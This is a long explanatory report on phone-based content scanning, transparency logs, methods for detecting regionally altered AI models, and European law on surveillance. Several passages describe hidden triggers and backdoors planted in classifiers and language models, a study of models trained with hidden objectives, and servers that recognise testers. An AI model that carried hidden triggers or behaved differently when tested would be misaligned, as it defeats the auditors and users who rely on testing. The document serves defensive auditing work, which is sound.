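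### The defence from Britain's security agencies

The fullest reply to the critics was *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), which argued that privacy and child protection were compatible. Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, technical director for cryptanalysis at GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, wrote it in their own names.

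Levy and Robinson began with the leads that investigators could lose to encryption. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from the American clearing house and referred 20,038 of them to local police forces. That year more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended police interviews voluntarily over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledged that they could not link individual reports to convictions. But once a service adopts end-to-end encryption, its servers can no longer check images, so at least some of these leads would disappear.

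Levy and Robinson also argued that critics had treated several kinds of abuse as one problem. Offenders who trade images might install an altered app that never reports them, which makes scanning a weak defence against them. A child being groomed is very unlikely to do so. For grooming, they suggested a language model on the child's own device that would recognise a risky conversation, warn the child and encourage them to report it. The provider would see the conversation only if the child chose to report it, so the model would not secretly send anything to the police.

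On function creep, Levy and Robinson agreed with the critics that nobody could prove which images Apple's system was set to detect, but considered this "relatively simple to fix". They proposed that child-protection organisations around the world agree on one list, with cryptographic assurances that it contained only child abuse images. The organisations could publicly vouch for the list, which auditors could check in private. Innocent images can trigger a match, but several independent checks already take place before a match is referred to the police. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

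A common list would improve on Apple's rule because no pair of friendly governments could add an entry by themselves, and a country that used a different list would have to depart from the common one openly. Cryptography can show that a vendor is using the agreed list, but it can't stop a government from ordering the vendor to use another. Levy and Robinson accepted that the legal and policy problems were probably harder than the technical ones, but thought they could be solved. Their case is therefore most convincing for countries where courts would block such an order, and weakest for those where the government controls the courts.

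### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the plan in 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, after researchers, campaign groups and politicians objected. In a survey of the field, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) report that civil society groups were especially alarmed that pressure from foreign governments would quickly extend such systems to other content.

In August 2023, Apple explained why it would not scan iCloud for child abuse images in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted it to do so. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new vulnerabilities for data thieves to exploit, and that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Two years earlier, Apple had said that the system's design and its own refusal to expand it would prevent scanning for other content.

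No government ever tested the safeguards, so the reversal doesn't prove that they would have failed. It does strengthen Apple's position if a government asks for a scanner now, because the company has already explained publicly why it thinks one would be dangerous.

### Proving where a list came from

Two of the researchers who had warned about Apple's system later looked for ways to make such a system more trustworthy. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three kinds of proof that work without revealing the list.

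| What the proof shows | Who benefits | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups have approved the list | Anyone | The groups could be mistaken or under pressure |
| A particular lawful picture is not on the list | Anyone worried about that picture | Nobody may think to ask about other pictures |
| A user's photo was wrongly matched | That user, after a delay | The harm may already have happened |

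The second kind would help against the altered abuse image described above. If the Tiananmen photo's fingerprint had been on the list, the service could not have produced a valid proof that it was absent.

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas et al., 2023) builds a similar check into each decision to block something. The phone turns the item into a number h, raises it to a secret random power a and sends the result, hᵃ, to a server. The server raises this to its own secret power b and returns hᵃᵇ. The phone then removes a, which leaves hᵇ, and looks that up in a database whose entries have the same form. The server never learns h, and the phone can't test items against the list without the server's help.

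If the phone finds a match, it checks the signatures of the organisations that chose the entry, along with a proof that the entry belongs to the published list. If any check fails, the phone treats the item as harmless. To allow such proofs, the server joins the entries' digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair and repeats this until one digest is left. In a list of about a million entries, 20 digests can connect any entry to that final one. Auditors can collect the successive final digests from independent witnesses to see how the list changes.

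In this system an organisation can't deny having listed a political poster, because its signature is on the entry. A government could still seek a regional configuration in which phones accept only its own agency's signature. That change would be small, but it would leave evidence in the software.

The computing demands appear manageable. Scheffler and colleagues describe their methods as practical, efficient and compatible with existing systems. In the design by Thomas and colleagues, storage grows in proportion to the number of signatures each entry needs. If a signature takes 64 bytes, the signatures for a list of 100,000 entries take up 6.4 megabytes with one per entry and 32 megabytes with five. The demands on people are likely to be greater, since every group that approves the list needs legal permission to hold abuse images and staff who can bear to look at them.

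Those people also make mistakes. *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications* (Teague and Cohney, 2024) cites Irish police as saying that more than 10 percent of the images they received from the American clearing house in 2020 were not child abuse material. That figure is for images sent to the police, so the error rate for a vetted list could be much lower.

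Teague and Cohney's main criticism is that a proof of absence works only for people who know what to ask about. Their example is the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, which published allegations of war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan. Police raided the broadcaster to identify its source. If the police had added the leaked images to a list of forbidden images, phones could have revealed who else had copies. Hardly anyone outside the investigation would have known which images to ask about.

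It is also hard to prove that no similar fingerprint is on the list. Apple's system requires an exact match, so one proof of absence would cover a given fingerprint, but many other systems accept near matches. A 96-bit fingerprint has 147,537 possible values within three bits of it, counting the fingerprint itself, and more than 11 trillion within ten bits, far too many to rule out one by one.

### Why a classifier is harder to verify

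All these proofs require the list to have separate entries that an organisation can examine and sign, as in the systems that *Outside Looking In* (2022) calls matching models. A classifier has no separate entry for "nudity", because its millions of parameters work together on every picture. Changing one parameter alters the scores of many pictures slightly.

A vendor can still publish a digest of the classifier's file so that owners in different countries can check that they have the same file. This would reveal a separate model for one country, but not a hidden function present in every country's copy, like the secret face recognition that Jain and colleagues built into an image-matching model.

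Outside groups could try to certify the pictures used for training, as they would certify a list, but they would also need proof that the vendor had used those pictures and no others. Even then, the model could have a second target although every picture belonged in the training set. Abelson and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft genuine abuse images so that a model trained on them also reacts to something else.

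Testing gives weaker assurance, but it is practical. If researchers run 10,000 varied protest photos through a classifier and it flags none, they can be about 95 percent confident that it flags fewer than 0.03 percent of such photos. But the test wouldn't show whether it recognises a particular dissident who wasn't in any of the photos. Levy and Robinson count testability as a point in favour of a grooming detector. Testing would probably reveal a detector that reacted to ordinary political talk, but it could easily miss a rare phrase chosen as a secret trigger.

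General-purpose models restore some of the advantages of a list. If a written policy file names the forbidden categories, child-safety groups could sign it, but they would be certifying only the instructions, not how the model applies them.

### Proving which model ran

A phone might hold an approved model but run a different one. Research on proving which model produced an output has focused on data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that takes digests of the data passing in and out of a group of AI computers. The operator keeps a table linking each digest to its prompts and answers. When an inspector picks a digest, the operator sends those prompts and answers to a separate facility, which repeats the work and tries to reproduce the same data exactly. If the operator had secretly used a different model, the answers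 would usually differ, so the digests would not match.

The operator can choose how much data each digest covers. In one example, a digest covers 150 small packets of network traffic from two prompts, so checking it takes little computation, but the operator has to store many digests. A single digest for a whole month would take almost no storage, but checking it would mean repeating a month of computation.

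This would be difficult to do on phones, because an inspector would need the original input, such as the owner's messages and photos, to repeat the work. A record detailed enough for inspection could itself be used for surveillance.

Owners could do some of the checking themselves, since they already have the input. If a vendor published its model, someone whose phone had blocked a photo could run the same photo through the published copy on another computer and compare the results. This would work only for decisions the owner can see, because a phone that silently reported a photo would leave the owner no result to compare. Even proof that the approved classifier had examined a photo would not rule out a second program examining it too.

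## How a regional change could be noticed, and what owners could do

To rule out a second program, someone has to account for all the software on a phone, not just the approved classifier. A vendor can help by publishing a record of everything it releases, and researchers can buy phones in different countries and compare them. The fifth premise of the argument for concern is that such checks would not reliably prevent or expose a repressive change. This premise looks strong for an update aimed at a handful of people but much weaker for a change to every phone in a country. Even then, finding the change is easier than working out what it does.

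### How a transparency log works

A vendor can add entries to a transparency log but can't secretly change or remove them. Each entry contains the digest of one release. The log's operator combines the digests in pairs, as in the scheme for checking lists of banned images, until only one digest, called the root, is left.

Suppose a log has four releases with digests a, b, c and d. The operator computes one digest from a and b together, called ab, another from c and d, called cd, and the root from ab and cd. In a full version of the system, a phone about to install the third release would go through four steps:

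1. It computes c from the file it has received.
2. It gets d and ab from the log.
3. It combines c with d to get cd, then ab with cd to get a root.
4. It compares this root with the published one and installs the file only if they match.

If someone has changed the file, c and the root will both be different. This check, called an inclusion proof, stays small as the log grows. In a log with 1.8 million entries, it takes at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each.

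When the vendor adds two more releases, e and f, the new root is the digest of the old root and ef together. Anyone who kept the old root can use ef to calculate the new one. If the result matches the published root, nobody has altered the first four entries. Google can't delete a test entry that somebody mistakenly added to one of its logs, at index 39, without breaking this calculation.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one containing a malicious release to show the victim and another to show everybody else. Each tree would pass both checks. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this by keeping a copy of each root and signing a new one only if it extends the last one they saw. If phones accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator can't use a private tree without the witnesses' help.

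### A trial on Linux updates

In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability*, Hof and Carle (2017) designed a log for Debian, a free operating system based on Linux, and loaded it with 3,010 past releases from April 2015 to June 2017. Users' computers had to download only about 5.5 kilobytes per release to run the checks. The log needed 396 gigabytes of storage after two years because it also held the programs' source code.

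Hof and Carle guard against an operator that keeps two trees by having each log enter its root in a log run by another organisation. Only some users need to check the second log. If the operator can't tell which users do, it risks exposure whenever it shows anyone a false tree.

Hof and Carle also described an attack that follows all the log's rules. The attacker releases a malicious version 1.2.1, gives it only to the victim, and immediately releases a clean version 1.3.0 to everybody. Both versions are in the log, but hardly anyone has a copy of 1.2.1 to examine. They proposed a minimum interval between releases, or an alert whenever two came too close together.

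Alerts work only if normal releases follow consistent rules, and Debian's did not. Several hundred programs at a time had no matching source code. Every changed program had a new version number in 1,717 releases (57 percent), but in the rest some did not, and some releases had thousands of such cases. Hof and Carle concluded that Debian would need a stricter release process before such irregularities could trigger security alerts. A log of regional AI files would have a similar problem, because vendors' software already differs between countries in many harmless ways, such as Apple's separate message filters for Brazil and India.

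The Debian log kept the source code, so its users could also check what a program was meant to do. They did this with reproducible builds, which ensure that anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. If that file differs from the one the vendor distributed, the vendor used different code. Signal supports this check on Android, but davek points out that Apple makes it impossible for iPhone apps.

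Reproducible builds don't work well for AI models. Outsiders would need the training data, which vendors rarely publish, and enough computing power to repeat the training. Even then, small rounding differences between chips could give them slightly different parameters. An exact match would confirm how the vendor made the model but wouldn't reveal everything it does.

### Which phones and servers have logs

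Google has the most extensive logs for phones. One covers the operating system on its Pixel phones, and others cover its Android apps and the parts of Android it updates separately, called Mainline modules. To check a Pixel, the owner connects it to a computer and runs a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE", according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*. Because the check happens after installation, it can expose an unlogged system but doesn't stop the phone from installing one.

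Few owners will ever run the program to check an update. That matters little if everyone gets the same file, because one researcher can check it for all of them. But with a targeted update, the evidence is only on the target's phone, so the target has to look for it.

It's unclear how independent the checks on the newer logs are. davek calls Google's log "independently witnessed", but Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* says the company still plans to connect that log to a public network of witnesses. Google says the same about the log for its apps, and it encourages outsiders to monitor both in the meantime. Google says third parties already check the Pixel log continually.

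Each entry in the app log lists a digest, the digest's type, the app's name and its version number, but not the countries where Google distributes the file. According to Google, one archived log from 2026 has 1,797,152 entries, which would be about 4,900 a day even if spread over a whole year. If a government ordered Google to make a special version for one country and Google logged it, the entry would look like any other.

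Even then, anyone who obtained the file could use the log to prove that Google had released it, and a company that knows it is creating permanent evidence has more reason to fight the order.

Google told Help Net Security (*Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*) that no single employee can publish software without triggering these checks. That protects users from a rogue insider, which is a different danger from an order that the whole company obeys. Google is also working to open the system to outside developers, whose apps the current logs don't cover.

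### Whether the logs cover models and policy files

The app log records whole app files, so it covers a model or policy file only if Google packages it inside the app. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, downloads its models separately. Google's description of the app log doesn't mention these downloads or separate settings files. A vendor could therefore change a separately delivered model or policy file in one region without creating an entry in this log.

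Android has a weaker safeguard for models. Google says AICore can't reach the internet directly and has to download them through a component called Private Compute Services. The component's source code is public. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022) states that this route limits downloads to "pre-specified global ML models". A special Gemini Nano for one country would be hard to reconcile with that description, and researchers could look for a change in the public code. But the description is four years old, and without a log, outsiders can't easily check that every phone received the same model.

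AI models are as easy to log as small files, because the digest of a 7-gigabyte model is no longer than the digest of a five-byte policy file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a system that already records model signatures in a public log, mainly for models that developers share on websites. If a phone maker did the same and named the countries that received each file, anyone who read the log could see a regional change.

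In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) present a prototype that records how a model was made, including its training data, settings and later changes. They tested it by adapting two existing language models. They assume that whoever runs the log is trustworthy, though they expect vendors to run some logs themselves. The records could reveal tampering by a contractor, but a vendor acting on a government's orders could record a false history.

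### Apple's log for its AI servers

When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of AI servers. The phone first checks what software a server is running and sends no data unless that software appears in a public log. This check is automatic, unlike the Pixel check. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it.

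Apple also made it hard to single out one person's requests. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential proves that the request is valid without revealing who sent it. An attacker who took over one server would therefore struggle to direct a chosen person's requests to it. By contrast, a phone has to identify its chip before Apple approves the installation of an update. If phones could fetch updates anonymously, a vendor would find it much harder to send a special version to one person, though it could still send one to a whole country.

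In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to servers in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to publish all the software on those servers too, but said the protections would be "gradually ramping" up over the summer. Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, offered less outside verification at first. An external auditor examined the design for the first release, and Google promised to give others ways to verify it later.

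Apple's log covers the servers but not the software on the phone. davek, who helped build Google's competing system, calls this kind of arrangement "security theater" because altered software on a phone could intercept the data before the phone checked the server. The criticism is fair for targeted updates. A server log also doesn't help people whose requests go elsewhere, as requests from phones in China reportedly do.

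A digest of a model file also does not prove which parameters the computer uses. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) describes an attack that the company's researchers developed to swap a model's parameters as the computer loads it. A log therefore has to cover both the model and the program that loads it.

### Comparing phones from different countries

To test for a regional change, researchers could buy the same phone model in several countries, which doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. They would install the same system version on every phone and set each one up with a local SIM card, account and language. Once the phones had been running long enough to download their models and settings, the researchers would extract the files and compare their digests. Finally, they would run the same inputs on every phone and compare the results.

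A vendor can make a rule depend on the billing country or region code as well as the location. If two phones behave differently, researchers can change one of these details at a time to find the cause. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a similar method for finding changes between releases, in which the tester compares one version with the next while keeping the region, policy and task the same. A test for regional changes would keep the version the same and vary the region.

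The number of phones needed depends on how many people receive the altered version. If a share f of phones has it, a randomly chosen phone lacks it with probability 1 − f, and k phones all lack it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The probability of finding at least one altered phone is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

| Share of phones altered | Chance of finding one with 30 phones | With 300 phones | Phones needed for a 95% chance |
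|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 0.003% | 0.03% | About 3 million |

Researchers can find a change that affects a whole country by comparing one phone from that country with one from elsewhere, which a newspaper or university could afford to do. But no research group could test 3 million phones to find an update sent to one person in a million.

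These odds are for phones chosen at random, and researchers can improve them greatly by choosing more selectively. Suppose a government has altered the phones of 200 people in a country of 20 million phone owners, and 100 of those people are among the country's 2,000 journalists and activists. Researchers who picked owners at random would need to check about 300,000 phones for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If they picked from the journalists and activists, of whom 5 percent are targets, they would need to check 59. Phones from volunteers in groups that a government is likely to target are therefore far more useful than phones from a shop.

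The formula also holds only if the test detects the change on every altered phone. Comparing files comes close to this if the researchers can extract all the files, but comparing behaviour may not. If the AI reacts only to one politician's name and nobody tries that name, the researchers will miss the change on every phone. They would then need to try more varied inputs, because buying 300 more phones won't help.

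Behaviour can also differ by chance, because many language models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose a model refuses 5 of 100 prompts on a phone in one country and 10 of 100 in another. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 18 percent of the time. If the model refused 50 of 1,000 prompts in one country and 100 of 1,000 in the other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

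Organisations with many phones could watch for changes continuously. Chung and Badhe outline a system in which devices report brief records of events, such as data going to a new destination, without including the messages or pictures involved. The system records missing reports as missing rather than assuming those devices are safe. It also leaves out results for very small groups of devices to protect privacy, which is sensible in an office but could hide an update sent to one or two people.

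### Finding a difference without understanding it

Comparing two files may show only that they differ, for example if they are encrypted, as Apple's safety files were. If the vendor encrypts each phone's copy with a different key, every copy looks different even if the contents are the same, so comparing them reveals nothing until somebody decrypts them.

For server-side checks, researchers have to compare answers instead of files, but the same formula applies with accounts in place of phones. However, the operator may recognise a test account by its history or the kind of prompts sent from it, and treat it as an ordinary foreign customer. Russia's Max messenger already shuts down when it detects analysis tools.

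Secret triggers are also hard to find by trial and error. Suppose a model behaves normally until it sees a particular two-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible phrases. At 100 tests a second, trying them all would take about 290 days, and trying every three-word phrase would take nearly 40,000 years.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a classifier can hide a trigger that no feasible amount of testing will find, if testers can only submit inputs and see the results. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. It shows that such a trigger is possible, but a government could often settle for something cruder.

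Researchers are better at finding hidden behavior when they can inspect a model's internals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only submit prompts, failed. Outsiders who study a phone's AI may be able to extract its parameters, but they are unlikely to have its training data.

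*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that tries to find triggers directly. Language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a hidden behaviour, and suitable prompts can make them reproduce parts of those examples. The scanner collects this text and searches it for likely triggers. It needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a model that subtly softened its summaries of one party's speeches would be much harder to catch.

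Auditors can compare a regionally altered model with the ordinary version from another country, which was not possible in these experiments. They can see which parameters changed and concentrate on inputs that produce different outputs from the two versions. This comparison would not reveal a hidden function that the vendor had put in every country's model.

Documents can fill only some of the gaps. Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, used public documentation to assess four systems: Apple's programming interface for on-device models, Private Cloud Compute, Google's AICore, and Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular screenshots. For all four, the documents didn't settle whether the system properly controls every use of outside tools and every transfer of data, and tells users about each one. Their method also assumes that the vendor isn't malicious, since a malicious one could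 forge the evidence users see.

Whether the fifth premise holds technically depends on the type of change. A vendor would struggle to hide a new model or a readable policy file sent to a whole country. It could more easily hide the purpose of an encrypted file, or a server rule that recognised testers. A targeted update to files that no log covers could go unnoticed for years.

### What owners can do

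An owner who distrusts an update can decline it, but then the phone goes without its security fixes. Attackers often study a fix to learn how to exploit phones that don't have it, so a dissident who declines an update to avoid a possible scanner may make their phone easier to infect with spyware. Declining system updates also doesn't stop every change, because phones download some models and safety files separately.

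Turning off an AI feature, where the vendor allows it, has fewer drawbacks because the owner keeps the security fixes and loses only the feature. But the switch is part of the software that the owner distrusts. An outsider can see that message summaries have stopped, but would have to examine the software to confirm that no other component still analyses the messages. An employer or parent who manages the phone may also control the switch.

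Owners of some Android phones can replace the operating system. GrapheneOS, for example, is a version of Android for Pixel phones that comes without Google's apps and services. Its source code is public, and the phone maker doesn't control its updates. Owners must trust the GrapheneOS developers instead, and they may lose AI features they wanted. The chips and some of their low-level software still come from the original manufacturers.

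Many phones don't let their owners install a different operating system. An iPhone checks at every start that Apple has signed its operating system, and some Android makers also lock their phones. These locks stop a thief or a border guard from secretly installing altered software, but they also mean that only the vendor can remove a component the owner doesn't want.

Apps can discourage owners from changing the operating system even on an unlocked phone. Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether a phone is running software Google has certified. A bank may use it to keep out phones that criminals have tampered with, but the same check can reject GrapheneOS. On newer versions of Android, the strictest level also requires a security update from the past year, so a phone whose owner declines updates can fail too. Where people need an app to bank, pay taxes or enrol a child in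 school, its developer has considerable power over which operating system they use.

A law could take away owners' remaining choices. Lord Nash's amendments called for tamper-proof software. Owners could remove that software if they could replace the operating system, so vendors would have had good reason to lock every phone against such replacement.

### Running an open-weight model

People can also choose their own AI, such as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The owner can compare the file's digest with other people's, keep the same version for years and disconnect the computer from the internet while using it. A vendor can't alter that copy remotely, and researchers everywhere can study the same file. Small open-weight models run on phones, and larger ones on a good laptop.

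Open-weight models aren't necessarily neutral. Alibaba offers open-weight versions of Qwen, and if a developer has trained a model to avoid a subject, it will do so in every country. Users can compare its answers with those of a model developed elsewhere, or use a version that someone has retrained, though they then have to trust that person as well. Users who run an open-weight model instead of the phone's built-in one also lose features that need close links to the phone's other software, such as notification summaries.

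Replacing a phone's assistant with an open-weight model is a good way to avoid censored summaries, but it offers little protection against a scanner built into the phone, because the operating system stays the same.

Unusual choices can attract attention. In a place like Xinjiang, where officials investigated people just for using Zapya, an unfamiliar operating system might put a phone's owner at more risk than the software it replaced. The safest choices are ones that many people make for ordinary reasons, such as turning off a feature because it drains the battery.

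Few people have the time or skill to replace an operating system or inspect a model, and those who do mostly protect only themselves. Checking for changes can help many more people, because if one researcher in a country finds an altered policy file and publishes it, everyone there with the same phone can learn about it.

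## Legal limits on governments and companies

A researcher who finds an altered policy file can publish it, but only a court, a regulator or public pressure can usually make the vendor withdraw the file. The legal half of the fifth premise is that the law would not reliably prevent or expose a repressive change. How true this is depends mainly on the country. In most of Europe, there are good arguments under human rights law against software that reports its owners, and weaker ones against software that only blocks content.

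### The human rights test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, and its Article 8 protects private life and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) sets out what a government must show to justify interfering with them:

1. The interference has a basis in a law that people can read and whose effects they can foresee. If officials act in secret, the law must also clearly limit their discretion.
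2. It serves a legitimate aim, such as protecting national security, preventing crime or protecting other people's rights.
3. It is necessary in a democratic society, which means that it must be proportionate to the aim and include adequate safeguards against abuse.

The Convention sets a similar test for limits on free expression. Suppose a country with 10 million phone owners requires every phone to run a classifier that detects terrorist recruitment videos. In one version of the law, the phone blocks a matching video and keeps no record. In another, the phone sends the video and the owner's name to the police.

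| Part of the test | Phone blocks the video | Phone reports the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clear law | Needs a public definition of the banned videos | Also needs rules on who receives, keeps and deletes reports |
| Legitimate aim | Yes | Yes |
| Necessity and proportionality | Possible with a narrow category, a notice to the owner and a way to appeal | Unlikely, because police would be searching everyone without suspicion |

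The blocking and reporting versions could both fail on the first point if the law mentioned only "extremist material" and left the definition to a secret policy file. They differ more on proportionality. A person whose phone wrongly blocks a news report loses access to it, but can appeal if the phone shows a notice. With the reporting version, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would give the police the names of about 10,000 innocent people. Neither version should pass if the category were insults to the president.

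In 2018, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that police cameras that check number plates interfere with the privacy rights of every driver they check, even if the system finds no match and deletes the data immediately. On that reasoning, a government would have to justify blocking software to every phone owner, even if the software found nothing and stored nothing. The ruling doesn't bind other countries, however, and it concerned checks by the police, not by a person's own phone.

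### Podchasov v. Russia

In July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide data for decrypting the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying that all six had turned on end-to-end encryption and that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. A Moscow court fined the company, and another court later ordered the app blocked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, and 34 other people challenged the security service's order, but the Russian courts found that the order didn't affect their rights.

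In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Russian law required services like Telegram to store the contents of everyone's messages for six months, and data about those messages for a year. It also gave the security services direct access to this material without requiring them to show the company a court's authorisation. The court found these powers too broad and the safeguards inadequate. It also held that requiring services to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked weakening encryption for all users.

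Two parts of the court's reasoning would help someone who suspected a secret update. Podchasov had no evidence that officials had read his messages, but the court held that the existence of the law was enough, since people can't find out whether they are under secret surveillance. The court also held Russia responsible for storage carried out by a private company, because Russian law required it. A government would therefore be responsible for a compulsory scanner even if a phone maker ran it.

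The ruling on encryption rests on a technical claim that Russia did not refute. Privacy International told the court that a company could comply only by issuing an update that "could not be targeted at specific users". But Apple already approves each system installation for the individual phone, so a government could argue that an update for six suspects would leave everyone else's encryption intact. Another group, the European Information Society Institute, listed software implants on suspects' devices among the less intrusive alternatives. It argued that the cost and labour of such methods are an advantage because they force the police to choose their targets. The judgment is therefore a stronger precedent against a scanner on every phone than against a targeted update with a proper warrant.

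The judgment quotes a warning from the EU's data protection bodies that client-side scanning would probably lead to "substantial, untargeted access" to unencrypted content on people's devices, although the case did not concern such scanning. Two days later the court found another violation of Article 8 in *Škoberne v. Slovenia*, which the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as a case about retaining communications data. The court does not appear to have ruled on device scanning since.

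The judgment had little effect in Russia, which had stopped being a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022. The court could still rule on events before that date, but a Russian law of June 2022 had ended enforcement of its newer judgments. The court awarded Podchasov none of the 10,000 euros he asked for because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient. By March 2026, Russia required an unencrypted messenger on every new phone and had begun mass blocking of Telegram.

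The ruling matters more in countries still bound by the Convention, including Britain and every EU member. Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) interprets it as a message to other European governments considering back doors in encrypted messengers. The legal scholars van ’t Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2024) note that the ruling came when encryption was central to legal debates in many countries.

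### The EU's bans on sorting people and predicting crime

The EU's AI Act restricts some of the ways a phone's AI could single people out. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording. The Act bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation.

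A phone feature in France that picked out Uyghur faces would probably break this rule, although its list mentions race and not ethnicity. But the ban exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, such as images, and the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement. The second exemption could matter a great deal if the police ran the system. The ban also covers only biometric data, so it wouldn't apply to a feature that singled out people with a Uyghur keyboard or a prayer app.

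The Act also bans assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Xinjiang's points system, which deducted points for a person's age, beard and ethnicity, resembles the assessments this rule forbids. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. It also doesn't cover a classifier that reports a banned picture, because the classifier detects something a person already has and doesn't predict what they will do.

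The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret these bans. They are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields (2025) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the exceptions mean.

National security is a much larger gap. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its recital 24, reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, extends this exemption to civilian systems used for national security, with or without changes. If an intelligence agency used an ordinary photo classifier to look for dissidents, that use would fall outside the Act. The Convention would still apply, and under it national security can justify surveillance only if the measure passes the rest of the test.

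The Act also protects mainly people inside the EU. It defines "placing on the market" as supplying a system on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying a system for use in the EU. The Act could therefore bar a vendor from selling a face-sorting feature in Paris but not from supplying it in another region. A European company that operated the system itself might still fall under the Act as its user.

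The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the dates on which the rules take effect.

| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans, including those on biometric categorisation and crime prediction |
| 2 August 2025 | Most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates child abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent |
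| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists biometric categorisation among high-risk uses, so systems that escape the ban may still face the duties for high-risk uses from December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a banned practice at 35 million euros or 7 percent of turnover. For a vendor with a turnover of 300 billion euros, 7 percent would be 21 billion, which could easily exceed its profit from a small repressive market. But the fines apply only to what the Act covers, which leaves out most of what a vendor might do in that market.

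The newest ban can protect people and also encourage filters on their devices. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company whose image generator could foreseeably produce the banned images needs reasonable safeguards, such as content classifiers, filters and abuse detection. This gives vendors a good reason to build classifiers into their image generators, though it does not require phones to search their owners' photos.

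### EU rules on updates and personal data

Owners who decline an update because they fear it contains a scanner usually lose its security fixes too. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses this by requiring manufacturers to provide new security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions "where technically feasible". Manufacturers must also let owners opt out of automatic security updates or postpone them.

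These duties apply from 11 December 2027 to phones placed on the EU market from then on, and to older phones only if a vendor substantially modifies them. If the rule works, an owner could refuse a new photo classifier and still receive the fix for a flaw that spyware exploits. The weak point is the exception for feasibility, because a vendor might say that a fix depends on other parts of the new system. A vendor might also call a scanner a security feature because it looks for scams as well.

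The same law requires products to protect programs and settings from changes "not authorised by the user". That wording could support a complaint about a secretly altered policy file. The vendor would probably reply that the user authorised its updates by accepting the terms of use, and no court appears to have decided the question. Manufacturers must also keep a list of their software's main components, but they don't have to publish it, so it may help a regulator more than an independent researcher.

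In the law's recitals, the European Union also describes foreign suppliers as potentially risky if their home country can impose intelligence duties on them without democratic oversight or a right to appeal to an independent court. National governments may restrict products on these grounds. A European government worried about an update ordered by Beijing could therefore act against a Chinese phone maker before anyone found a malicious file.

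Data protection law covers some of what the AI Act misses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, whether it comes from facial images, typing or a list of installed apps. It also applies to companies established in the EU when they process the data of people who live elsewhere. If a phone reports its owner to the vendor, the vendor can't deny responsibility by arguing that the data never leaves the phone.

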